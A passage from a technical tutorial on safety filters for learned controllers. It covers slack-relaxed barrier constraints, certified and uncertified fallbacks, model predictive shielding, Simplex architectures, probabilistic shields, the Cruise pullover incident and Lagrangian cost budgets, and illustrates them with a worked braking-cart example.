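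The multipliers change with the state, so a weight that is large enough in one state may be too small in another. If one unit of action changes ḣ by b instead of 1, closing a gap of d takes an action of d/b, and the multiplier becomes 2d/b². At b = 0.1, the weight has to be a hundred times larger than at b = 1. When a quadrotor's thrust points almost at right angles to an obstacle, extra thrust barely affects the approach, so b is close to zero and the necessary weight can exceed any fixed value. A designer who relies on exactness therefore has to bound the multipliers over the whole region that the guarantee covers. For the cart, braking enters the condition with b = 1 and the required braking is at most 1 in every feasible state, so a weight of 2 is enough everywhere.

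A recent filter for a simulated four-legged robot shows the squared case in closed form. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train five neural networks to predict whether the robot will avoid a failure such as a fall over the next few steps. The filter corrects the policy's action when the predicted safety would drop too fast. Its constraint is b·u + σξ ≥ c, where the vector b describes how the action affects predicted safety, σ is the standard deviation of the five predictions, and ξ is the slack, with a squared penalty of weight λ = 1,000. If the proposed action falls short by d, the corrected action still falls short by

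σξ = d × σ²/(λ‖b‖² + σ²)

With σ = 0.2, this leaves 0.004% of the gap open when ‖b‖ = 1 and 29% when ‖b‖ = 0.01. The program has no actuator limits, and its single constraint has a solution whenever b is not zero, although Ju and colleagues describe the slack as a relaxation for cases where strict feasibility is impossible. In practice, the filter leaves part of the gap open whenever it intervenes and the networks disagree, even slightly.

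The scaling also allows the largest violations where the networks disagree most, because an unreliable prediction is a poor basis for a large correction. A robust filter instead adds a margin where predictions are uncertain. Ju and colleagues compensate in part by giving more weight to the pessimistic networks when they combine the predictions. In simulations with pushes and uneven ground, their method kept the robot on its feet more often than an unfiltered policy or a different learned barrier did. This is good evidence that the filter helps, but it enforces only a soft constraint.

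The same algebra applies to V-OCBF. Its penalty is also squared, so the filter uses some slack whenever it has to correct an action, even if it could meet the constraint without any. This slack can be close to zero, but not exactly zero.

### The three cart runs with slack

In the three runs, a filter with a linear penalty weighted above 2 would apply exactly the required braking when the brakes can deliver it and full braking when they cannot. The slack is the part of the required braking above 1 m/s².

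| | Time with slack | Largest slack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.2 s | 0.19 m/s² | Stays clear of the wall |
| Run 2 | 2.2 s | 0.70 m/s² | Passes the wall line by 2 mm |
| Run 3 | 1.6 s, until impact | 3.9 m/s² | Hits the wall at 2.45 m/s |

For the first 0.62 seconds, Run 1 is the same as with the hard filter. The required braking then exceeds the limit, and the relaxed filter brakes fully for 1.23 seconds. By then the cart is 1.77 metres from the wall and moving at 1.38 m/s, and the barrier condition is feasible again. The cart then creeps toward the wall without reaching it.

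In Run 2 the filter brakes fully from the start. After 2.18 seconds the cart is 0.63 metres from the wall and moving at 0.82 m/s. The required braking then drops below 1 m/s² and the filter starts to ease off, although continued full braking would stop the cart 0.3 metres short of the wall. The cart crosses the wall line at about 6 mm/s and stops 2 mm beyond it.

The proof holds only if the intermediate function ψ = p − v stays non-negative. While the filter used slack, ψ fell from 1.8 to −0.18. Once the slack is back at zero, the barrier condition pushes ψ up toward zero, but ψ never reaches it. As long as ψ is negative, the condition does not guarantee that the distance p stays positive. The cart crosses the line about 3.5 seconds after the filter last used slack, so a record of the slack would show zero at the moment of contact.

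The violation can be larger than two millimetres from other starting positions. If the cart starts at 4.55 metres instead of 4.8, full braking can still stop it 5 centimetres before the line. With the relaxed filter, it crosses the line at 0.2 m/s and stops 7 centimetres beyond.

In Run 3 the filter brakes fully until the cart hits the wall at √6 ≈ 2.45 m/s, the lowest impact speed any controller could achieve with these brakes. A coasting cart would hit at 4 m/s, so braking removes about 62% of the collision energy.

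### The case for relaxing the safety constraint

The main argument for slack is that when no action meets the constraint, as in run 3, the hard program returns nothing, while the relaxed program still returns the best action available. *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Yaghoubi, Fainekos and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for a car in dense traffic. Its filter keeps the probability of a collision within a short planning horizon below a chosen limit. If another driver swerves into the lane or brakes so suddenly that no action meets the limit, the car should still take the least risky action it has. The paper therefore adds slack to the risk limit, with a linear penalty and a very large weight. In a simulated lane change among 15 other vehicles with a limit of 10%, the slack was non-zero only at two instants, when the limit could not be met.

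*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds that designers cannot foresee every disturbance. Even a small error in the assumptions can make a predictive filter infeasible, and this tends to happen when the system most needs a recovery action.

Relaxing the constraint also need not weaken the original theorem. With an exact penalty, the relaxed filter chooses the same action as the hard filter whenever the hard filter has a solution. Any proof that covers a set of states where the hard filter stays feasible therefore applies unchanged to the relaxed filter, and the hard filter had no guarantee outside that set.

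This is a convincing reason to relax the constraint. But the claim that slack is harmless because it is zero whenever possible depends on several further conditions.

The claim holds only if the penalty has the right form. With a squared penalty alone, slack is positive whenever the filter intervenes, so the claim is false for V-OCBF and for the filter of Ju and colleagues. The practical effect may be tiny at a high penalty weight, but the designer has to show how large it is.

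The weight must exceed the multipliers in every state that the guarantee covers. Yaghoubi and colleagues note that their relaxed and original programs agree as the weight goes to infinity. An actual program has a finite weight, and calling that weight "very large" does not show that it exceeds the multipliers.

The guarantee also depends on the solver's accuracy. Solvers stop within a tolerance, so a computed slack of zero is only accurate to within that tolerance. Raising the weight as a precaution can make this worse, because the program then mixes very large and very small quantities. Wabersich and Zeilinger recommend a large weight on one of their slack variables, but only up to the numerical limits of the solver. Adding a small margin to the constraint is a relatively easy fix when the solver error is known.

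The most serious gap is that the exact penalty theorem covers only one optimisation problem at one instant, so zero slack now does not prevent slack later. Run 1 needs slack only because the filter brakes so little at first. If the filter had braked fully from the start, the required braking would never have exceeded 0.5 m/s², and the run would have needed no slack.

For the same reason, a relaxed program returns the least bad action only in the sense that it minimizes the slack at this instant or over the current plan. In Run 2 the filter kept the slack as small as possible at every instant, but the cart still crossed a line that steady full braking would have kept it from crossing.

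### Bounds on the violation

Some guarantees do hold for relaxed filters, and the simplest follows from a limit on the slack. If δ never exceeds δ_max and α(h) = γh, then h satisfies

ḣ ≥ −γh − δ_max

and a system that starts in the safe set never goes below h = −δ_max/γ. The safe set becomes slightly larger, by an amount that depends on the slack. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for disturbances. If a disturbance is small but never dies out, the system still converges to an enlarged version of the safe set, and a larger disturbance means a larger set.

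For the cart with both gains equal to 1, applying this argument twice shows that p never falls below −δ_max. The largest slack in Run 2 was 0.70, so the cart could pass the line by at most 0.7 metres. It passed the line by 2 mm, so the bound held but was loose. To use the bound as a guarantee, a designer needs to know δ_max before the run, which requires knowing how far the brakes can fall short in the worst state the system might reach.

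Another option is to relax how fast the system may approach the boundary, while keeping the condition at the boundary hard. Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, study filters that use the condition

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −ω α(h(x)), with ω ≥ 0

The program optimises ω along with the action, with a squared penalty for departing from a preferred value of ω. At the boundary h is zero, so the right-hand side is zero for any ω, and the constraint is not relaxed where relaxing it would be dangerous. The squared penalty is harmless because ω affects only how early the filter intervenes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe set stays forward invariant, provided that at every boundary state some action makes h increase. One variable ω is enough even for filters with infinitely many constraints, such as those that check every instant of a simulated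 backup manoeuvre.

For the cart, the proviso fails at 1 m/s and above. With ψ as the barrier, ω acts as an adjustable final gain, and no value of that gain can compensate for brakes that are too weak at the boundary p = v.

### Minimal violation and priorities

When constraints conflict, the slack penalties also determine which one is violated. In the earlier example, a cart must brake at 0.7 m/s² or more to avoid the wall, and at 0.5 m/s² or less to avoid a vehicle close behind. With equal linear penalties, any braking between 0.5 and 0.7 has the same total slack of 0.2, so the choice depends on the remaining term in the objective, which favours staying close to the policy's action. Since the policy proposes no braking, the filter picks 0.5, and the wall constraint takes all of the slack. With heavy squared penalties of equal weight, the filter picks about 0.6 and splits the violation.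 With a large linear penalty that weighs the wall twice as heavily, it picks 0.7 and fully satisfies the wall constraint. If the designer has not chosen the weights with such conflicts in mind, the preference for staying close to the policy's action may determine which collision becomes more likely.

Solving two problems in sequence prevents the filter from increasing slack to improve performance. In the simpler of two schemes that Wabersich and Zeilinger describe, the first problem finds a plan with the least total slack. The second fixes the slack at those values and finds the action closest to the policy's proposal. This gives the same result as the hard filter whenever the hard filter has a solution, and it needs no weight to trade safety against performance. The first problem depends only on the current state, so the software can solve it while the policy is still computing its proposal.

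This approach guarantees the smallest planned violation possible for the given model, plan length and method of adding up slack. It does not rank the safety constraints by importance, so the designer still has to weight them differently or add another problem to the sequence that minimises the most important violation first.

### Soft-constrained predictive control

Keeping the violation as small as possible at each step does not guarantee where the system ends up. Researchers in predictive control have studied this as a question of stability, which here means that the system converges to a chosen steady state and, once close, stays close.

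Designers usually relax the constraints on the state, penalize violations in the cost and keep the actuator limits hard. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, explain why this can invalidate the standard stability proof. That proof shifts the old plan by one step, adds a final action from a simple controller and shows that the new plan costs less. If the designer also relaxes the terminal constraint, the plan may end in a state where the simple controller would need more than the actuators can deliver. Even if they can deliver it, the last state may violate a constraint, and the extra slack penalty can cancel the reduction in cost.

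Their design restores the proof for linear systems. The terminal set becomes larger because it has to respect only the actuator limits, not the state constraints. One part of the slack relaxes the constraints for the whole plan, by enough that they contain a region around the plan's last state where the simple controller can hold the system. The other part covers any additional violation at individual steps. The last state then never needs additional slack, so the shifted plan is valid and has a lower objective value.

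Zeilinger and colleagues prove that, under their relaxed controller, the system converges to any permitted steady state from a larger set of starting states than the hard controller can handle. Their penalty combines a squared term, which makes tuning easier, with a linear term. If the linear term's weight is large enough, the penalty is exact, meaning that the controller behaves like the hard one whenever the constraints can be met. Designers can also keep some state constraints hard.

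The scheme also works with a robust controller, which guarantees that the system withstands disturbances up to a size the designer picks without violating any constraints. If a larger disturbance occurs, the soft constraints are relaxed, and the system remains stable as long as the disturbance stays within a second, wider bound.

Stability still does not guarantee safety, because a controller can violate constraints while converging to its target. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that earlier methods of this kind usually come with a proof of convergence to a steady state, and that such a controller may violate constraints for longer in order to approach its target.

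### Returning to the safe set

Wabersich and Zeilinger's second scheme, the predictive control barrier function, is meant to return the system to the safe set itself. Their simpler scheme minimizes the slack, but there is no proof that the system ever becomes feasible again. For example, suppose a four-step plan has slack 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. One step later, the shifted plan has slack 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. The total is still 0.5, so the shifted plan can't be used to prove that total slack decreases.

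The method solves this by making the constraints slightly stricter at each later step of the plan. When a predicted state moves from two steps away to one, its constraint loosens, so it needs less slack. If each step is stricter than the previous one by 0.05, the shifted plan needs only 0.25, 0.15, 0 and 0, and the total falls from 0.5 to 0.4. For the end of the plan, the method uses an ordinary control barrier function, which ensures that the slack on the terminal constraint can also decrease. This function may be conservative and cover only a small region.

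Each state has a least total slack, computed with the stricter constraints and a sufficiently large weight on the terminal slack. It is zero when a plan without violations exists and positive otherwise. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the least total slack, as a function of the state, is a control barrier function, with the sign reversed from the convention used here. A system that starts anywhere in a region they specify converges to the set where this function is zero, and a system that starts in that set stays there. During the recovery, the filter's second problem still selects the action closest to the policy's proposal, so the policy still has some influence on the action.

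This is the most complete guarantee among these methods, but the stricter constraints make the set to which the system returns smaller than the set in which the original hard filter was feasible. The theorem requires an accurate model and a start within the specified region. It guarantees convergence over time, but sets no deadline for the return and no fixed limit on the violation along the way.

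Such a recovery is useful when a violation is reversible, as when a motor runs too hot for a few seconds or a vehicle drifts slightly out of its lane. But the cart's brakes can only slow it, not move it back from the wall, so no recovery controller can undo the collision in Run 3.

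## Fallback modes: what protects the system when the filter finds no action

A designer can keep the safety constraint hard instead of relaxing it, and prepare a fallback (a substitute action or controller) for when the filter finds no acceptable action. Most fallbacks are simple, such as braking fully, hovering in place or pulling over. How much of the guarantee remains after the switch depends on whether someone has proved that the fallback works from every state in which the software can trigger it.

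### Certified and uncertified fallbacks

A certified fallback comes with that proof. An uncertified fallback is one the software uses because it has no other option, such as an emergency stop after the solver reports that its optimization problem is infeasible. The same manoeuvre can be either, depending on what triggers it.

Suppose the cart's filter switches to full braking at the first moment when its program has no solution, and keeps braking until the cart stops:

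| | Distance at the switch | Speed at the switch | Stopping distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4.23 m | 2.62 m/s | 3.42 m | Stops 0.8 m short of the wall |
| Run 2 | 4.8 m | 3 m/s | 4.5 m | Stops 0.3 m short of the wall |
| Run 3 | 5 m | 4 m/s | 8 m | Hits the wall at 2.45 m/s |

Run 2 ends better with full braking than with slack, which let the cart cross the wall line. But full braking provably works only from states with p ≥ v²/2, and the filter's program can also become infeasible outside that set, as in Run 3. Switching to full braking only when the program becomes infeasible is therefore uncertified. To certify the fallback, the designer has to base the trigger on the fallback's own safe set, so the system switches while full braking still works.

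The certificate also holds only if the cart can brake as hard as the proof assumes. On the slope from the earlier example, the brakes slow the cart at only 0.8 m/s². From the switching state in Run 1, the cart then needs 4.28 metres to stop, but the wall is 4.23 metres away, so the cart hits it at about 0.27 m/s.

### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding ties the trigger to the fallback by checking, before every action, that the fallback would still work afterwards. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes a shield that repeats four steps:

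1. Predict the state that the learned policy's proposed action would lead to.
2. From that predicted state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated path stays safe and reaches an invariant set, where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, apply the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, discard the proposed action and apply the backup policy's action from the current state.

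The last step needs no new check because either the shield simulated the backup from this state one step earlier and found the path safe, or the backup is already partway along such a path.

For the cart, the backup is full braking, and the invariant set contains every state where the cart stands still at or before the wall. The reserve p − v²/2 is the distance that would remain if the cart braked fully from now on. Full braking leaves the reserve unchanged, while one 0.2-second time step of coasting reduces it by 0.2v metres.

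Run 1 starts with a reserve of 1.5 metres, and each coasting step at 3 m/s uses 0.6 metres. The shield accepts two such steps, which leaves 0.3 metres, and rejects the third. The cart then brakes to 1.4 m/s. At that speed a coasting step uses only 0.28 metres, so the shield accepts one more. After that the cart brakes to a stop 2 centimetres from the wall. Run 2 starts with a reserve of 0.3 metres, so the shield brakes from the first step. Run 3 starts with a reserve of −3 metres, so no choice of backup can help.

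Bastani proves the guarantee by induction. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can safely bring the system from there into the invariant set within N steps. The claim is that a system in a recoverable state will also be in a recoverable state one step later:

- If the shield accepts the proposed action, the next state is recoverable because the simulation has just confirmed it.
- If the shield applies the backup instead, the system moves one step along a path that leads safely into the invariant set. The rest of that path still does so, and the next state is therefore recoverable. If the system was already in the invariant set, the backup keeps it there.

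Since every recoverable state is safe, a system that starts in one stays safe forever. As with the earlier filters, the proof holds for any learned policy.

The shield does rely on other assumptions. The model must be known and deterministic, perception must be accurate, and the system must start in a recoverable state. The hardware must carry out the backup as simulated, and someone must have proved that the final set is invariant. Computing time is less of a problem, because the shield can treat a check that runs out of time as failed and apply the backup.

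Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving to the right. In runs of 200 steps, the learned policy was safe even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy's share of safe states fell to almost zero, while the shielded policy's stayed at 100%. A shield should handle this kind of change in conditions, but the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiment. The method for computing the invariant set requires polynomial equations of motion, so Bastani used a polynomial approximation for the cart and pole, and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold in such cases.

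Later versions drop the assumption of a known, deterministic model. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics with a statistical model that also estimates its uncertainty. Its shield accepts states from which the backup succeeds with high probability, so its guarantee is probabilistic. If the shield runs at every training step, these checks take up most of the training time.

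### The Simplex architecture

Pairing a capable but unproven controller with a simple, proven one is an older idea than shielding. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex architecture to about 20 years earlier. The architecture has an advanced controller that normally runs the system, a baseline controller that keeps the system safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers verify the baseline controller and the decision module before deployment, but not the advanced controller.

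The decision module must switch early enough to allow for inertia and for the time until its next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule in which the module takes the set of states from which the baseline controller can recover, shrinks it by the furthest the state could move in one time step, and switches as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. For a cart with a top speed of 3 m/s and steps of 0.2 seconds, the module would switch when the cart came within 0.6 metres of the edge of the recoverable set.

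*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the fallback software (the safety controller and the decision module) to run in every control cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either one, the proof no longer applies, however carefully engineers verified the code.

Researchers disagree about how much of the verification should rest on the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. A second school assumes nothing about the backup. The software can still verify each backup plan while the system runs, so this second approach doesn't necessarily justify uncertified fallbacks.

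*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. At each step, an unverified baseline controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the advanced controller's next command. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system would stay within its constraints while executing the sequence and then repeating the last command forever. The module stores each accepted sequence in place of the previous one. If it rejects a new sequence or runs out of time, the system executes the next command of the stored sequence.

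The safety proof again uses induction, because the module only replaces one permanently safe sequence with another. The proof holds even if both controllers are wrong, provided the model is accurate, the checker is correct and the system starts with a safe sequence in storage. In a case study of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks alone handled collision avoidance. With the architecture in place, all 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

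Simplex is still a standard proposal for learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds its design around it. The learned controller proposes behaviour, but the controller's authority over the machine depends on the runtime checks.

### Backup barrier functions

Model predictive shielding and Simplex switch abruptly between two controllers. A backup barrier function instead uses the same simulated backup manoeuvre to correct the action gradually. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the designer starts with a small set of states that a backup controller can keep safe, then enlarges it to include every state from which the backup controller can safely reach the small set. The enlarged set gives one constraint for each moment of the simulated manoeuvre.

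For the cart, the distance to the wall after τ seconds of full braking is

h(τ) = p − vτ + τ²/2, for τ between 0 and v

The distance is smallest at the end of the manoeuvre, when τ = v and h equals the reserve p − v²/2. Using the reserve as the barrier, with a gain of 1, gives the condition

v(1 − a) ≤ p − v²/2

Full braking makes the left side zero, so the condition has a solution whenever the reserve is zero or more. Run 1 requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s² at the start and Run 2 at least 0.9 m/s², both within the brakes' limit. The original barrier condition had no solution in Run 2. Run 3 would need 1.75 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so the condition correctly has no solution there.

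This works because one constraint at the end of the manoeuvre covers all the others. Cohen and colleagues note that papers on backup barriers routinely impose the barrier inequality at every moment of the manoeuvre, which makes feasibility harder to analyse. In Run 2, this stricter version with a gain of 1 rules out even full braking, because the simulated cart approaches the wall faster than the inequality allows while it slows from about 1.6 to 0.4 m/s. A gain of 1.3 fixes this, but no finite gain is enough for a moving cart that has exactly its stopping distance left. A backup can therefore work and still fail the barrier condition that the designer built from it.

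### When a shield has no safe action

Shields built from a finite model choose from a list of actions, and the list can be empty. The simplest rule is to name a default. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write it as a policy with two cases:

- If at least one action is safe in the current state, choose among the safe actions with the learned policy's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.
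- Otherwise, follow a default policy.

The formula does not specify the default policy. The shield stores every catastrophic action in a table so that the system never repeats one. If the table rules out every action in a state, any default action repeats a recorded mistake, so falling back on the default keeps the software running but offers no protection.

Other shields, called k-stabilising shields, may override the system's choices for at most k consecutive steps after an error, and must then return control. The safety specification still holds throughout. A designer could instead allow the system to violate the specification for up to k steps. This weaker guarantee still requires a proof that the system can recover within k steps from every state in which a violation can begin.

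Probabilistic shields block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool that computes, for each action in each state, the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. In the paper's example, an action may carry a risk of at most 5% over 15 steps. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the tool labels the state "dangerous" and allows the least risky actions. A shield that replaces actions after the policy has chosen them uses a fallback that the user supplies, which can be as simple as braking.

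*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser rule. When no action is safe enough, the shield allows every action whose risk is within a margin κ of the lowest risk available.

If the threshold is relative to the least risky action, the list of allowed actions is never empty, but the risk has no upper limit. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the safest action in some state fails 60% of the time. Both shields would allow that action, and with κ = 0.1 the second would also allow actions that fail 70% of the time. It would be false to say that the shield "limits risk to 5%" in such a state.

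Risk can also build up even when every action meets the threshold. Brorholt and colleagues point out that their shield is memoryless, so it does not account for risks the system has already taken. An action with a 5% chance of immediate failure is acceptable if the system can continue safely afterwards, and the shield applies the same limit again at the next state. Twenty such actions in a row have a 64% chance of failure.

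### Proving in advance that a safe action exists

The alternative is to ensure before deployment that the filter's list of allowed actions is never empty. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield does this for finite models. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to continuous states and actions in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a robot in a complex, changing environment does not always have a safe default action.

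Their method checks whether the safety rules are realizable, meaning that for every possible observation and every state of the shield's memory, some action satisfies all the rules. This is a stronger requirement than the rules being satisfiable in some situation. If the check fails, the designers have to change the system or its rules before deployment. The cart's rule "keep p ≥ 0" would fail because it doesn't account for the stopping distance. Changing the rule to "keep p ≥ v²/2" would let it pass, provided the cart satisfies the new rule at the start.

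No algorithm is guaranteed to finish such a check for every rule that refers to earlier states. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the rules to a class for which the check always finishes. They also assume deterministic dynamics, at least for the parts of the system that matter for safety.

Realizability also applies only to the rules as written. In one of the paper's introductory examples, an agent moves along a line and should never go below zero. The rule forbids steps below −1 whenever the agent's position is less than 1. An agent at 0.5 can obey this rule, take a step of −0.9 and end up at −0.4. The paper calls the example highly simplified and uses it only to explain the notation, but the example shows that a rule can always permit some action and still fail to prevent the outcome it was designed to prevent.

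### The Cruise pullover manoeuvre

Fallbacks on public roads also have to deal with states their designers did not foresee. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then drove forward again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The second movement was a fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the software was meant to carry out a manoeuvre after a collision "to minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible". Depending on the type of collision, the car would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is reasonable after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is itself a hazard.

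The most detailed public account is the engineering firm Exponent's root-cause analysis, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released in redacted form. It covers the first impact separately from what followed. To avoid the first impact, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, at about the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. It started 0.25 seconds beforehand and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either.

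The harm after the first stop came from two errors in how the software represented the situation. It lost track of the pedestrian's position and classified the frontal impact as a side collision, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software classified the location as unacceptable and moved the car, which reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

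A different fallback stopped the car. The pedestrian's body was obstructing the left rear wheel, and the resulting mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

The incident shows that a formal proof of safety for the pullover manoeuvre would depend most on accurate perception. Neither document describes such a proof, so this is not a case of a certified fallback failing. A shield could have simulated the pullover, found no obstacle and approved it, because the software's picture of the scene did not include a person under the car. Bastani's proof excludes this case by assuming accurate perception, but perception is likely to be least reliable just after a collision.

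Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car where it was. It estimated that the same fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles in total, so ordinary driving was unlikely to have revealed the problem earlier.

### The cost of frequent fallbacks

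A decision module that rejects every new plan would be perfectly safe, as Mehmood and colleagues point out, and also useless. Even a good fallback costs something each time it runs. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot whose backup stops it in front of an obstacle that it could have driven around. They measure this loss as recovery regret:

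recovery regret = average over visited states of [best achievable reward − best achievable reward after one backup action]

where only states in which the backup takes over contribute to the average. A backup that simply brakes tends to have a high regret, and the learned policy has no chance to learn the way around the obstacle.

One remedy replaces the backup action with a short plan. When the shield rejects a proposed action, a planner searches for the highest-reward sequence of actions that visits only states from which the original backup would still work. If it finds none, the original backup takes over. The original safety argument therefore still holds. Across 13 benchmark tasks, this method triggered its shield 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% more reward. The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so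 the method works only with short plans.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shield that waits until the last moment to intervene can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there permanently. The shielded cart showed a mild form of this when it braked, coasted and braked again. The shield that Jin and colleagues propose looks several steps ahead and picks the most rewarding safe action. They tested it only in small grid worlds, and its guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a state that the fallback controller covers.

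Frequent use of a certified fallback reduces performance but not safety. When the fallback is uncertified, each use could put the system in the situation of Run 3 instead of Run 2, so the frequency of fallbacks, for example in simulated traffic, is a measure of safety as well as performance.

### Whether stopping counts as safe

Most of these proofs end in a state where the system can remain indefinitely. Bastani's examples are a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering and a swimming robot treading water. Some such states need active control. A pole balanced upright is at rest, but a slight disturbance will topple it, so Bastani adds a feedback controller and proves that it keeps the pole within a small region around the upright position. A quadcopter can hover only until its battery runs out, so a proof that treats hovering as permanent does not cover the landing.

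Other machines, such as fixed-wing aircraft, cannot stop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of these aircraft could fly in circles that do not intersect, which gives a human time to intervene. For a car, they suggest steering to the side of the road before stopping. That is safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but it takes longer, and the software needs information about what is around and underneath the car.

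The cart can safely stop anywhere short of the wall because nothing else around it moves. A car that stops in a lane can still be hit from behind, even if its controller has met every constraint in the proof. A guarantee that covers that collision has to specify how far away the following vehicles are and how hard they can brake.

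## Soft penalties and cost budgets: constraints that hold only on average

Slack variables and fallbacks relax a constraint while the machine is running, whereas safe reinforcement learning usually relaxes it earlier, in the definition of the training problem. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and requires the average total cost per episode to stay below a budget. A policy can meet this requirement and still act unsafely in individual episodes.

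The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action and receives a reward and a cost, which is never negative. In many test tasks the cost is 1 for every step in which a robot touches a hazard or exceeds a speed limit, and 0 otherwise. Write R for an episode's total reward, C for its total cost and d for the budget. Training looks for a policy that solves

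maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. As Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues note in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, this is the most widely adopted formulation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain part of its appeal. Total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so an algorithm that maximises reward can also maximise reward minus a multiple of the cost.

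### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. It replaces the constrained problem with

maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the software estimates the average cost from recent episodes and adjusts the price, using a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

The price rises while the average cost exceeds the budget and falls when it is below.

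Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The careful route earns a reward of 10 at no cost. The shortcut earns 20 but crosses hazards at a cost of 200. After subtracting λ times the cost, the shortcut is worth 20 − 200λ, so it beats the careful route when λ is below 0.05 and loses when λ is above. If the budget is 25, the best policy takes the shortcut at random in 12.5% of episodes, for an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 11.25. Whenever violations earn reward, as they do here, the best policy uses the whole budget.

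The example also shows why training can oscillate, since a robot that always picks the better route switches each time λ crosses 0.05. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that the multiplier reacts only after violations have occurred, so the policy is unsafe while λ is small and too cautious once λ has grown large. Their method adds an extra correction whenever the cost exceeds the budget.

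*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof that the method converges to the best policy in the limit of infinite data. Analyses of such methods usually assume strict feasibility, which means that some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) lists this as a standard condition. Strict feasibility also limits how large the multiplier needs to be, and *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proves a bound of this kind. If some policy earns R₀ with an average cost ξ below the budget, and the best policy within the budget earns R*, the right multiplier is at most (R* − R₀)/ξ. For the robot, this bound is (11.25 − 10)/25 = 0.05.

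A budget of zero turns the average into a hard constraint, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are always zero. But no policy can have a cost below zero, so strict feasibility fails and the bound on the multiplier no longer holds.

### When no policy can meet the budget

Now suppose that moving hazards make some cost unavoidable, even for a robot that stands still:

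| Behaviour | Reward | Cost | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 20 | 200 | λ is below 0.0625 |
| Careful route | 10 | 40 | λ is between 0.0625 and 1 |
| Standing still | 0 | 30 | λ is above 1 |

All three exceed the budget of 25. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes raising the multiplier λ "until the constraint is satisfied", which never happens here. With η = 0.001, the first update raises λ from 0 to 0.175, and the robot switches to the careful route. λ then rises by 0.015 per update. After about 55 more updates, the robot stops delivering anything, but λ keeps rising.

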